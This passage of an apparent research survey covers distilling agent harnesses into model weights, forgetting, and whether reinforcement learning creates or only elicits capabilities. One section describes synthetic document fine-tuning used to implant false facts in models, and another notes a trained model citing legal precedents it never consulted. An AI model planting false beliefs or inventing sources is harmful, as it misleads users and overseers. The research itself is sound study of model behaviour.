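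Anchoring also makes the return test less informative, because it trains a model to give the same answer with and without the prompt. A model that had learned only to ignore its prompt would pass. The return test is therefore informative only if the model also does well on the removal test. All these results come from a single training run per setting.

### Changing the harness and the task

Many recent projects improve a model and its harness together and then test the new model in the new harness. In *EvoIn*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that a higher score could then mean either that the model makes better decisions or that it has got used to one harness's tools and instructions. They cite a study in which changing the harness shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 points.

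The researchers' own method uses the improved harness only during training. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads long documents through a few simple actions, such as searching or opening a range of lines. Claude Opus 4.7 spent ten rounds proposing better procedures for each kind of task. The model then tried training tasks under the best version, and the researchers kept the fully correct attempts. Another model, GLM-5.2, rewrote these to remove references to instructions and tools that existed only in the improved harness. Every test used the original harness.

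| What the model trained on | 23 practised kinds of task (%) | Six unseen benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Correct attempts from the original harness | 37.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct attempts from the improved harness, not rewritten | 45.0 | 19.7 |
| Correct attempts from the improved harness, rewritten | 46.8 | 28.2 |

Dou and colleagues found that rewriting attempts before training on them made little difference on the practised tasks, where the model scored 46.8% with rewriting and 45.0% without. On the unseen benchmarks, however, the model trained on unrewritten attempts kept almost none of its gain. It had learned to refer to its old environment. In one case it began with a check "as mandated in step 0", although its instructions contained no step 0, then called a tool that did not exist and ran out of turns. It ran out of turns on 19.4% of the unseen tasks,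 compared with 6.1% for the model trained on rewritten attempts. Ye, Lu and colleagues saw a similar but more severe failure in chemistry. When they trained their student directly on GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the better harness, its score in the minimal harness fell from 12% to 3%, largely because it kept calling tools that were no longer there.

The unseen benchmarks are also the fairer test because Dou and colleagues chose the best harness for each practised task using the same questions they later used to score the successor. The successor never trained on those questions, but the choice of harness may have favoured them.

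When Qwen did all the work without Claude or GLM, it rose to 42.0% on the practised tasks but stayed at 18.9% on the unseen ones. It had only 6,123 training examples instead of 12,035, but that probably doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement on unseen tasks, because a run with outside help reached 22.0% on them with just 1,752 examples. Improvement on unseen tasks seems to have depended on stronger models proposing the procedures or cleaning up the examples.

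All six benchmarks still involve long documents and the original set of actions. A stricter test would also change the harness. Ye, Lu and colleagues cite a study in which training coding agents with feedback from several harnesses did not improve their results in a minimal harness left out of training.

A transfer test for the billing model could replace the price with a refund, dollars with yen, or the programming language with one missing from the training data. It helps to change one thing at a time, because if the model fails on a yen refund in Java, the tester won't know which change caused the failure.

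### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can often do more with a statement in its context than with the same statement in its training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts that the model could not have seen before. They either put the facts in the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or trained the model on them, then asked questions that required some inference.

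One set of facts came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. The training data gave fictional celebrities' names followed by descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington being the director of a certain film, and the test asked for the name given the description. With all the facts in its context, the model was almost always right. After ordinary training, its accuracy was close to zero, because it was more likely to choose other names that it had been trained to produce in response to descriptions.

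The gap was smaller when the facts were related. Lampinen and colleagues built an imaginary world of 110 categories of animals and objects, in which, for example, "gruds" stood for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Training on 2,200 short articles about this world produced some correct reversals. The model may have inferred these from other facts, just as a model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds. Putting the articles in the context still worked better for reversals and for combining two facts into a third, and it helped somewhat even with plain rephrasings. Neither method did well when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else.

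Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by giving a model the documents as context, having it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the training data. The trained model then often matched or beat the one with the facts in its context. Context distillation works on a similar principle, so it should generalise better than training on the note about cents, but only to the kinds of use that the teacher demonstrated. The experiments used only one model, which is now old, and the text was mostly nonsense words, which may have made reasoning harder.

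Researchers also test whether a model keeps asserting a trained-in fact when someone disputes it. They do this by implanting false facts, since a model that repeats a true one may have learned it earlier. The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that presuppose the false fact, and the researchers train the target model on them.

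In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues examined which features of the documents make a model adopt the belief. They started with poor documents, which had contradictions, vague references to the fact and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with each other and state the fact directly mattered much more than making them look real. The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, especially one that gave the model technical descriptions. Testers should therefore vary how technical their questions are, as well as their content.

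*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares beliefs in the prompt with beliefs in the weights. Its researchers trained a model on documents that matched whatever facts its prompt contained, so that it would learn to treat those facts as true. This worked better than putting the facts in an ordinary model's prompt, but the model gave up the facts when a user argued against them over several turns. Models with a fact trained into their weights resisted better. However, each of those models was trained on 10,000 documents about its one fact, compared with 200 to 500 documents per fact for the prompt-based model, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

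Resisting argument is sometimes a fault in a successor model. If a customer's old accounting system accepts only decimal amounts, the billing model should stop using whole cents when the customer tells it to. To measure internalisation, a tester should push back with bad arguments, then check separately that the model still obeys a legitimate instruction to depart from the guidance.

### Looking for lost abilities

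Training that instils one habit can damage others. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions and found that it became substantially worse at recognising harmful posts, a task that was not part of the training. The retained share doesn't measure this damage, because every score in the formula comes from the trained task. The tester also needs a separate set of tasks, chosen before training, and the old model's scores on them. For the billing model, these should include tasks closely related to the new habit, such as physics code where floating-point numbers are correct, as well as unrelated work.

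Researchers disagree about whether self-distillation protects old abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration as guidance. The student learned new tasks better and forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. One model also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

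Hübotter and colleagues reported something similar for SDPO, their self-distillation method. They trained a model on programming problems, then tested it on instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more, even though those answers came from the same model with feedback in its context. This suggests that much of the protection against forgetting comes from training on the student's own text.

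In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then tested SDPO in continual training and got the opposite ranking, with SDPO forgetting more than GRPO and sometimes collapsing. They link this to larger drift in the weights and answers, and to a loop in which teacher and student amplify recurring flaws in each other's output.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with imitation of fixed text, and Hübotter and colleagues agree with them on that comparison. Only the ranking against GRPO is contested. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training on a single task, which gives a loop between teacher and student less time to build up. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also points out that Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher known good answers, while SDPO's teacher has to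 interpret feedback such as error messages. Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its token-by-token judgements are reliable. A company that retrains its billing assistant every month would need to repeat the forgetting test each time and compare the result with the original model as well as last month's, since a small loss in each round is easy to miss.

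## Can a model absorb everything that a harness does for it?

Two papers give opposite answers to this question. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) found that a student the same size as the model inside the harness scores lower than that model does with the harness, and they proved that on some tasks this gap is unavoidable. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) found that their trained model outperformed the original model with its harness, and that putting the harness back on the trained model did not help. The two teams used different harnesses, models and training methods, so both results can be right.

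### Students that stay below their teacher

Gai and colleagues began with two-layer models of about 680,000 weights, small enough to train from scratch. They used two tasks with exact rules. In one, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, and every bracket has to close in the right order. These strings form a Dyck language. The other is a small version of Sokoban, in which a player pushes one box onto a target in a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task had a familiar version, which resembled the training data, and an unfamiliar one, with a different mix of brackets or longer solutions.

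They then put the trained model inside a search harness. One harness, VGB, works by backtracking. The model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly from there. If the step lowers that chance, the harness undoes it with probability 1 − (new chance / old chance). For example, a step that lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 has a 75% probability of being undone.

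The other harness used A* search on Sokoban. It keeps a queue of positions, ranks each by the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed, and continues from the most promising one. From each position, it considers only the two moves the model rates most likely. With this harness, the tiny model solved about 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

The student learned from written logs of these searches, including the dead ends, and then had to produce a log and a solution by itself. Students trained from scratch on the logs scored lower than the original model did without a harness. Students that started from the original model's weights and trained on a mixture of logs and ordinary solutions scored about the same as the original. Gai and colleagues varied the share of ordinary solutions from 0 to 100%, the number of logs from 1,000 to 20,000, the length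 of training, the format of the logs and the puzzles they came from. No combination they tried produced a student of the same size that matched its teacher.

Some of the VGB students learned from a much cruder search than the one they had to match. In one version of the VGB harness, the verifier estimates the chance of success by letting the model finish the puzzle and checking the result. It did this once per judgement when the researchers generated the training logs, but 1,000 times when they tested the teacher.

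Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the VGB teacher. When A* was the teacher, the gap between teacher and student shrank from 65 points for the smallest students to 13 for the largest.

A simpler harness also helped, though less than the paper's main text suggests. When a verifier spots a mistake, this harness deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. On familiar strings, the original model scored 94.7%, the teacher with a perfect verifier 99.6% and one of the better students 97.0%. The retained share (the student's gain divided by the harness's gain) was therefore 0.47. On unfamiliar strings, the scores were 65.0%, 87.3% and 67.7%, and the retained share was only 0.12.

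Gai and colleagues then worked with a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. They switched off the model's private reasoning and used a harness called Branching, which arranges calls in a tree. At the bottom, the model writes several independent solutions. At each level above, it reads a small group of solutions and writes a new one. The largest tree starts with 64 solutions and reduces them to 16, then 4, then 1, which takes 85 calls.

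This tree solved 43.6% of 500 test problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. To train the student, the researchers joined all the solutions from each successful run into one long text and taught the same model to write the whole text in one go. The student levelled off near 36%:

retained share = (36 − 31) / (43.6 − 31) ≈ 0.4

The share is approximate because each of the three scores, measured on 500 problems, has a standard error of about two points. It is probably also too high for the 85-call tree. Students of small trees recovered most of their teachers' gains, but students' accuracy collapsed once the tree had three levels above its starting solutions, as the 85-call tree does. The 36% therefore seems to come from students of shallower trees.

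Training more of the student's weights added only about two points, but a student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher. Gai and colleagues conclude that the smaller student lacked capacity. However, the larger model is also better at mathematics before this training, so one would have to measure its gain from its own starting score to show that it absorbed more of the harness.

### Why finding a route is harder than checking a street

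Gai and colleagues suspect that the small students fail because they can't represent the harness's computation, however well anyone trains them. Their proof concerns routes through a graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them. In a city of one-way streets, for example, the junctions are points and the streets are arrows. The task is to decide, from a complete map, whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t.

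The map is a table with a row and a column for every junction. A 1 in row u and column v means that a street leads directly from u to v. The harness only needs the model to check individual streets, and each check takes one lookup in the table. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, starting with s. It queries the model for the streets that lead out of s, adds the junctions at their ends to the list, and repeats this from each new junction. When no new junctions turn up, the answer is yes if t is on the list. This procedure, *breadth-first search*, needs at most N² lookups for N junctions, or a million for a city with 1,000.

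The student receives the whole table and has to answer without the harness. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however large the map. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, any problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input size, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

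Deciding whether a route exists belongs to a class of problems called NL. A machine can solve these problems with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, and if the answer counts as yes whenever at least one series of guesses succeeds. In the city, the machine remembers only its current junction and a step counter, and guesses each turn. The route problem is among the hardest in NL, because every other problem in the class can be translated into a question about routes with little computation. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the route problem on every map, they could solve everything in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that they can't, though nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, no transformer of fixed depth can answer the route question in one pass for every map.

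Letting the student reason briefly before it answers doesn't change this, as long as the length of its reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million symbols and an alphabet of two, that could mean 20 tokens, and there are only 2²⁰ texts of that length, or about a million. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written and read off its answer. This adds just two layers to the circuit, so a model with such short reasoning is still within TC⁰. Gai and colleagues take this step from earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal.

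The theorem combines these facts. A harness can solve the route problem on every map using a model that only looks up single streets. If TC⁰ doesn't contain NL, no student of fixed depth with a short chain of thought can solve the problem on every map, whatever data it trains on.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to a student that can reason at length. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can do depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before backing up to try another. The number of written steps is proportional to the number of junctions plus streets. This search finds every junction that a driver can reach, so even a two-layer model can solve the route problem if it writes enough. Li (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, extends this kind of result to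 ordinary computer algorithms generally, with only modestly more steps. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. Gai and colleagues note that *Let Me Think!* (2025) includes a similar problem, on graphs whose edges run in both directions, that one long chain of thought can solve but a majority vote among many short chains can't. That result also depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

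Longer reasoning also complicates Gai and colleagues' account of their own experiments. The theorem assumes a short chain of thought, but their A* student writes out the whole search log and their Branching student writes out every attempt in the tree. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas the Sokoban grid always has 25 squares, with only about 25 million ways to place a player, a box, a target and up to three walls. The students may be too small for the task, or the logs may be too hard to learn from, but the theorem doesn't establish either explanation. Better results from larger students don't show which explanation is right, since larger models also tend to learn more from the same data.

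In a separate experiment, Gai and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning. They trained a three-layer model to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, by writing the first L steps of the calculation and then the answer. A harness that offered 16 tries at each step, with a perfect verifier, kept accuracy high for every L. Without the harness, the model's reasoning was long enough to match that accuracy only when it wrote at least 19 of the 20 steps. The experiment compared each model with itself inside a harness, so it tested the value of longer reasoning, not the transfer of a harness into weights.

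Extra layers can help too. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of junctions. A model with d layers can handle every map with up to 2^((d−20)/2) junctions, so adding two layers doubles the number of junctions it can handle. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 junctions, and the table for a city of that size has over a million entries. For maps that fit into a prompt, the limit on depth may therefore matter less than whether training can find the right weights.

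The theorem also concerns the worst case. A student that answers correctly on all but a few strange maps still fails by that standard, though the company using it may never notice. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that leading models were almost perfect on small graphs, and that transformers have more trouble learning the task as graphs get larger.

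Some long procedures fit into a few layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a four-layer model had to decide whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. It first trained with all the intermediate results written out. The researchers then removed half of the remaining results at each stage, until the model went straight from the bits to the answer with 100% accuracy. Its layers had learned to combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes four rounds for 16 bits.

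The number of steps is a poor guide to whether a model can absorb a procedure. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that even one-layer models can learn to skip the written steps when simulating simple state machines. The researchers think these models spread the intermediate states across the network's width instead of computing one state per layer.

### A model that beat its harnessed original

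Zhao and colleagues call their method on-policy harness self-distillation (OPHSD). It is the on-policy self-distillation described earlier, with a harness's work on the question as the guidance. The student is Qwen3-8B, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the harness's results.

They tested two harnesses. *Draft–verify* classifies texts using a memory of labelled cases. It retrieves five similar cases and has the model draft an answer. It then retrieves five cases with the same label as the draft and five with other labels, and has the model decide again. *Plan–solve*, for mathematics, has the model write an outline and then a full solution that follows it.

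They used draft–verify for two tasks. In LawBench, the model chooses criminal charges from 215 possibilities, and the F1 score penalises both missing and extra charges. In the USPTO task, it sorts chemical reactions into ten types. The table includes two methods that used no harness: GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, and OPSD, which is self-distillation from a teacher that sees the correct answer.

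| | LawBench (F1) | Retained share | USPTO (% correct) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 55.29 | | 30.07 | |
| Original model with harness | 60.22 | | 79.02 | |
| Trained with GRPO | 62.44 | 1.45 | 90.01 | 1.22 |
| Trained with OPSD | 64.25 | 1.82 | 88.01 | 1.18 |
| Trained with OPHSD | 69.51 | 2.88 | 90.81 | 1.24 |
| Trained with OPHSD, harness put back | 68.41 | | 83.62 | |

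OPHSD has a retained share of about 2.9 on LawBench and 0.4 on Branching. Part of the difference arises because the formula divides by the harness's gain, which was only 4.93 points on LawBench. Zhao and colleagues also report each method's best score from regular tests during training, about 20 for these two tasks. This favours all three trained models over the original, which had only one version.

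The mathematics results can't be used to calculate a retained share, because the original and trained models were scored differently. With one attempt per problem, the original model averaged 25.64% alone and 43.47% with plan–solve across four sets of competition problems. The trained models' scores count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. On that measure, OPHSD reached 69.50%, OPSD 66.68% and GRPO 66.57%. If the original model had a 25.64% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve about 91% of them within eight attempts. Its true figure would be lower because real problems vary in difficulty, but OPHSD's 69.50% isn't evidence that the trained model beats even the untrained one.

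Better evidence comes from the problems that the original model had solved only with the harness. On these, OPHSD improved the unaided pass rate by 85% in relative terms. Some of that improvement could be luck, because the researchers selected problems that the original had failed without the harness, and it would probably have solved a few of them on a second unaided run.

One problem shows what the student may have learned. It asks for the coefficient of x¹⁰ in f(f(x)), where f(x) = x + x² + x⁴ + x⁸ and so on. Part of the solution is to count the ordered sums of two powers of two that equal 10, so 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 both count. The harness's outline included this point. Without the harness, the OPHSD student checked whether the order mattered and got the right answer, 40, in seven of eight attempts. The OPSD student failed all eight, and in the attempt that Zhao and colleagues print, it counted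 the pair only once.

Adding plan–solve back to the trained model left its average mathematics score almost unchanged, at 69.13%. Adding draft–verify back did some harm. In one LawBench case, a man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model named both negligent homicide and intentional injury, which earned partial credit. With the harness, it received five similar cases, all involving intentional injury, and dropped the correct charge.

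Zhao and colleagues infer that the model has absorbed what the harness did for it and no longer needs it. But the harness may also have stopped helping because the model never trained with it. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding an informative harness after training recovers little of the benefit of training with it in place. For one 7-billion-weight model, the difference between the two approaches was more than 20 points.

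### Why the two results differ

Much of OPHSD's lead over the original model with its harness comes from labels. GRPO and OPSD, which trained without a harness, also beat the harnessed original on both classification tasks. All three trained models learned from 10,000 labelled examples, whereas the harnessed original could consult only the labelled cases that had already appeared in the test. OPHSD's lead over the best model trained without a harness is a rough estimate of what the harness added to training. On LawBench, it leads OPSD by 5.26 points, slightly more than the harness added to the original model's score. On USPTO, it leads GRPO by only 0.80 points, whereas the harness added 48.95 points to the original's score. The LawBench harness may well have taught the model something extra, but on USPTO the labels account for nearly all of the gain.

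Gai and colleagues also used correct answers, but only to discard Branching runs that ended in a wrong answer. Their student could learn only from solutions its teacher had found.

Labels don't always help this much. Ten reaction types are much easier to learn from labels alone than the task in the chemistry experiment from *Harness-Zero*, where the student had to work out which starting materials would produce a given molecule. When Ye and colleagues gave the reviewer the correct answers in place of the harness's guidance, 98.6% of the training attempts succeeded with its corrections, but the trained student scored only 15%. When the reviewer had the guidance and no answers, 59.4% of the attempts succeeded and the student scored 30%. A reviewer that has the answer can steer the student straight to it, and the student learns little that it can use on another molecule.

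The training text probably also matters. Gai and colleagues trained their students to write a complete record of the search. Zhao and colleagues trained their student only to write a better answer in its own words, with corrections at each token. Writing the complete record is much harder, and the A* student trained on nothing else failed almost completely.

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, offer a more direct comparison. Their harness helps a model answer questions about a software project. Besides search tools, it keeps a record of progress, imposes an order of work and checks draft answers. GPT-5.5 produced successful runs with this harness, and the researchers used them to train a model with 9 billion weights. They then took away everything except the tools. These are scores out of 100 from an AI judge:

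| Model | Full harness | Tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| Trained on complete runs | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| Trained on separate decisions | 75.7 | 72.0 |
| Then trained on runs with less and less support | 76.5 | 77.0 |

For the bottom two rows, the researchers split the runs into separate decisions and added the reasoning behind each one, such as what evidence was still missing and whether to stop. The final model did slightly better with tools alone than its predecessor did with the full harness. Training on complete runs made with the harness caused performance to collapse when the harness was removed. Dependence on the harness can't be the only cause, because a model trained on complete runs made with tools alone scored only 32.5 when tested with tools alone. The training methods also differed in how much text the model learned from. Even so, the same harness led to either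 a collapse or a large gain, depending on how the researchers presented its work to the student.

Complete records can also become too long for a model to reproduce. Gai and colleagues tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter proof model. Trees with five to seven calls were not clearly better than a single call. A 40-call tree clearly did better, but its record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model can process at once.

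The depth of the harness explains more of the disagreement. Draft–verify and plan–solve each make two model calls, while the Branching trees make between 3 and 85. With the smallest trees, Gai and colleagues' student recovered most of the gain, so the two papers roughly agree when their harnesses are similar in size. Their results diverge for deep trees, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

Zhao and colleagues' student was also larger, with 8 billion weights, and could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, which left room to draft, compare and reconsider. The Branching student had 1.7 billion weights and had to write out a whole tree of solutions without private reasoning. Gai and colleagues' findings suggest that more weights and longer reasoning should both narrow the gap.

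The evidence suggests that a model can absorb a harness of two or three calls if it has room to reason, and that training with labels can then make it outperform the harness. Gai and colleagues have shown that deep searches are much harder to absorb, but they trained every student by imitation. Training the Branching student with Zhao and colleagues' method, on the same problems and with the same labels, would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the training method.

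### What has to stay outside the weights

Suppose the billing assistant's harness looks up the current exchange rate between the dollar and the yen. A successor can learn when it needs the rate, how to request it and how to round the result, but training cannot supply next Tuesday's rate. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) shows formally that a model without the tool can only guess, token by token, the text that a search would return. If four digits of the rate are unpredictable, the guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

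Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between procedures and access. They consider plan–solve fully absorbable, because it only changes how the model works on a question it already has, and live web search and running code impossible to absorb. Draft–verify falls in between, since the model can learn to reason from earlier cases but no longer has the cases. In a sample of 40 LawBench answers from late in training, another model classified 97.5% as citing a specific past case, although the prompt contained none. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the student has learned the harness's way of reasoning. The habit is also a risk for lawyers, who would be better off with the file of past cases, because a model that cites precedents without consulting one may invent them.

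A simple test before training is to remove the outside information from the harness and see how much of the harness's benefit remains. If most of the benefit remains, it comes from the procedure, and training can probably transfer it to the model.

Running code differs from web search because the output of a self-contained program follows from the program, so a model could in principle work it out by reasoning for long enough. The small model that learned eight-digit addition without written working absorbed a calculation of this kind. The question is then how much reasoning or memorisation is needed. *T1* (2025) analyses a model that checks sums by memorising a table of them. The amount it has to memorise grows with the cube of the range of numbers, and a calculator removes the need for the table. Reasoning alone isn't enough for a program that reads a customer's database, because its output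 depends on records that the model has never seen.

External memory can also be impossible to replace, even when it holds nothing new. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) covers models that read their input one symbol at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. Such a model can absorb any tool that has a fixed number of internal states and exchanges only a limited range of messages, but it can't absorb an unlimited tape that it can write on. Without the tape, it needs at least 2ⁿ internal states to compare two strings of n bits (over a million for 20 bits), while a single small model with the tape can handle every length. This bound doesn't apply directly to transformers, because they can look back at their context, but that context is also limited.

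Dou and colleagues suggest that a model can learn when to use a tool, which one to choose and how to interpret the result, while the tool itself stays outside the model. On 60 chemistry test tasks in *Harness-Zero*, for example, the original model checked its chemical formulas with a software library only when the harness was attached. The trained student ran the check on all 60 without the harness, but this did not replace the knowledge of reactions that the harness had also supplied.

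Behaviour learned in training is also less dependable than a rule enforced in code. Some of the harness rules in *Harness-Zero* were automatic, such as one against repeating a failed call. On the tasks where that rule had changed the original model's behaviour, the student followed it unaided in 22 of 31 cases. If the billing company's successor model handled money correctly in 99% of calls, it would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 calls. The company can probably delete the note about whole cents, but it should keep the check that blocks floating-point prices.

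## Does training create a new capability or make an old one reliable?

Even before training, the billing assistant stored money correctly in some tasks without the note. A successor that does so nearly every time is more useful, but it may not do anything its predecessor couldn't. *Elicitation* is training that makes a behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it within a realistic number of attempts. *Capability creation* is training that enables a behaviour the model couldn't produce before within that number. A test that allows one attempt per problem can't distinguish the two.

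### Counting attempts

The usual way to look for the difference is to give the old model many attempts. With k attempts and a success rate of p, the formula for repeated sampling gives the chance of at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training raises its single-try success rate to 50%, a 25-fold improvement, it may only have made reliable what the old model could already do with 100 tries and a verifier to pick out the correct answer. But if the old rate was one in a hundred million, 100 tries would succeed only about once in a million, and an 87% chance of success would take about 200 million tries. Training that raised this rate to 50% would let the model solve a problem that it could not, in practice, solve before.

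Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

A test score is an average over problems, so it doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across them. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time scores 5% with one attempt but over 99% with 100. Training that turned the second model into the first would raise its single-attempt score tenfold but leave it unable to solve half the problems.

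### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier, mostly on maths and programming, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

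One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single training run on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 problems kept for testing. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
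| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, the last 300 steps raised the score at one attempt by only 3.2 points. They also lowered the score at 256 attempts by 4.4 points, which means the model could no longer solve about 36 problems in that many attempts. Some of the early gain at one attempt probably came from better formatting and coherence, since the original models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

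The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its original had missed but missed four that the original had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes the model better at finding solutions it already had but somewhat reduces their variety. Making the trained model's answers more random didn't restore the lost coverage.

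Even their own results don't always show the narrowing. On MATH500, an easier test, all six training methods they compared finished slightly above the original model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), although a test with so little room for improvement can't show much expansion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, whose score at 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, however, so on a test of that size the drop would be just one problem.

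Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, clearly beat its own starting model at every number of attempts. A verifier can only grade what the student writes, but the teacher's solutions contained methods that the student would rarely or never have found alone.

### Do lucky guesses count?

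Pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and this matters when the number of attempts is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. If the judge was right, the original model had caught up at high numbers of attempts largely by reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

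Wen and colleagues also prove that training favours sound reasoning even when the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound solutions average 0.9, which is above this, and flawed ones average 0.1, which is below it, so GRPO makes sound solutions more likely. But the proof assumes that some attempts already succeed. It shows how sound solutions become common without explaining how a model finds the first one, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

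Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on the grade-school test GSM8K, and for five of six on AIME.

A solution that they print as an example of correct reasoning shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts, so it gets the right answer, 73. Its final formula was correct, so this was more than a guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

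The programming results are better evidence against lucky guessing, because a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The original models still caught up with the trained models on three programming benchmarks. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the effect in maths, but they can't explain all of it.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the model's attempts succeed. With a 10% threshold, a model gets no credit for a correct guess it makes once in a thousand attempts, but it also gets none for a sound proof it finds that rarely. The two sides disagree about those rare successes.

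### Problems that no attempt solves

Longer training alone doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails, because GRPO has no successes to reinforce. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems with a pass@k near zero, for k up to 128, even with longer runs and larger batches. Another reply, that researchers stopped training too early, therefore doesn't apply to such problems.

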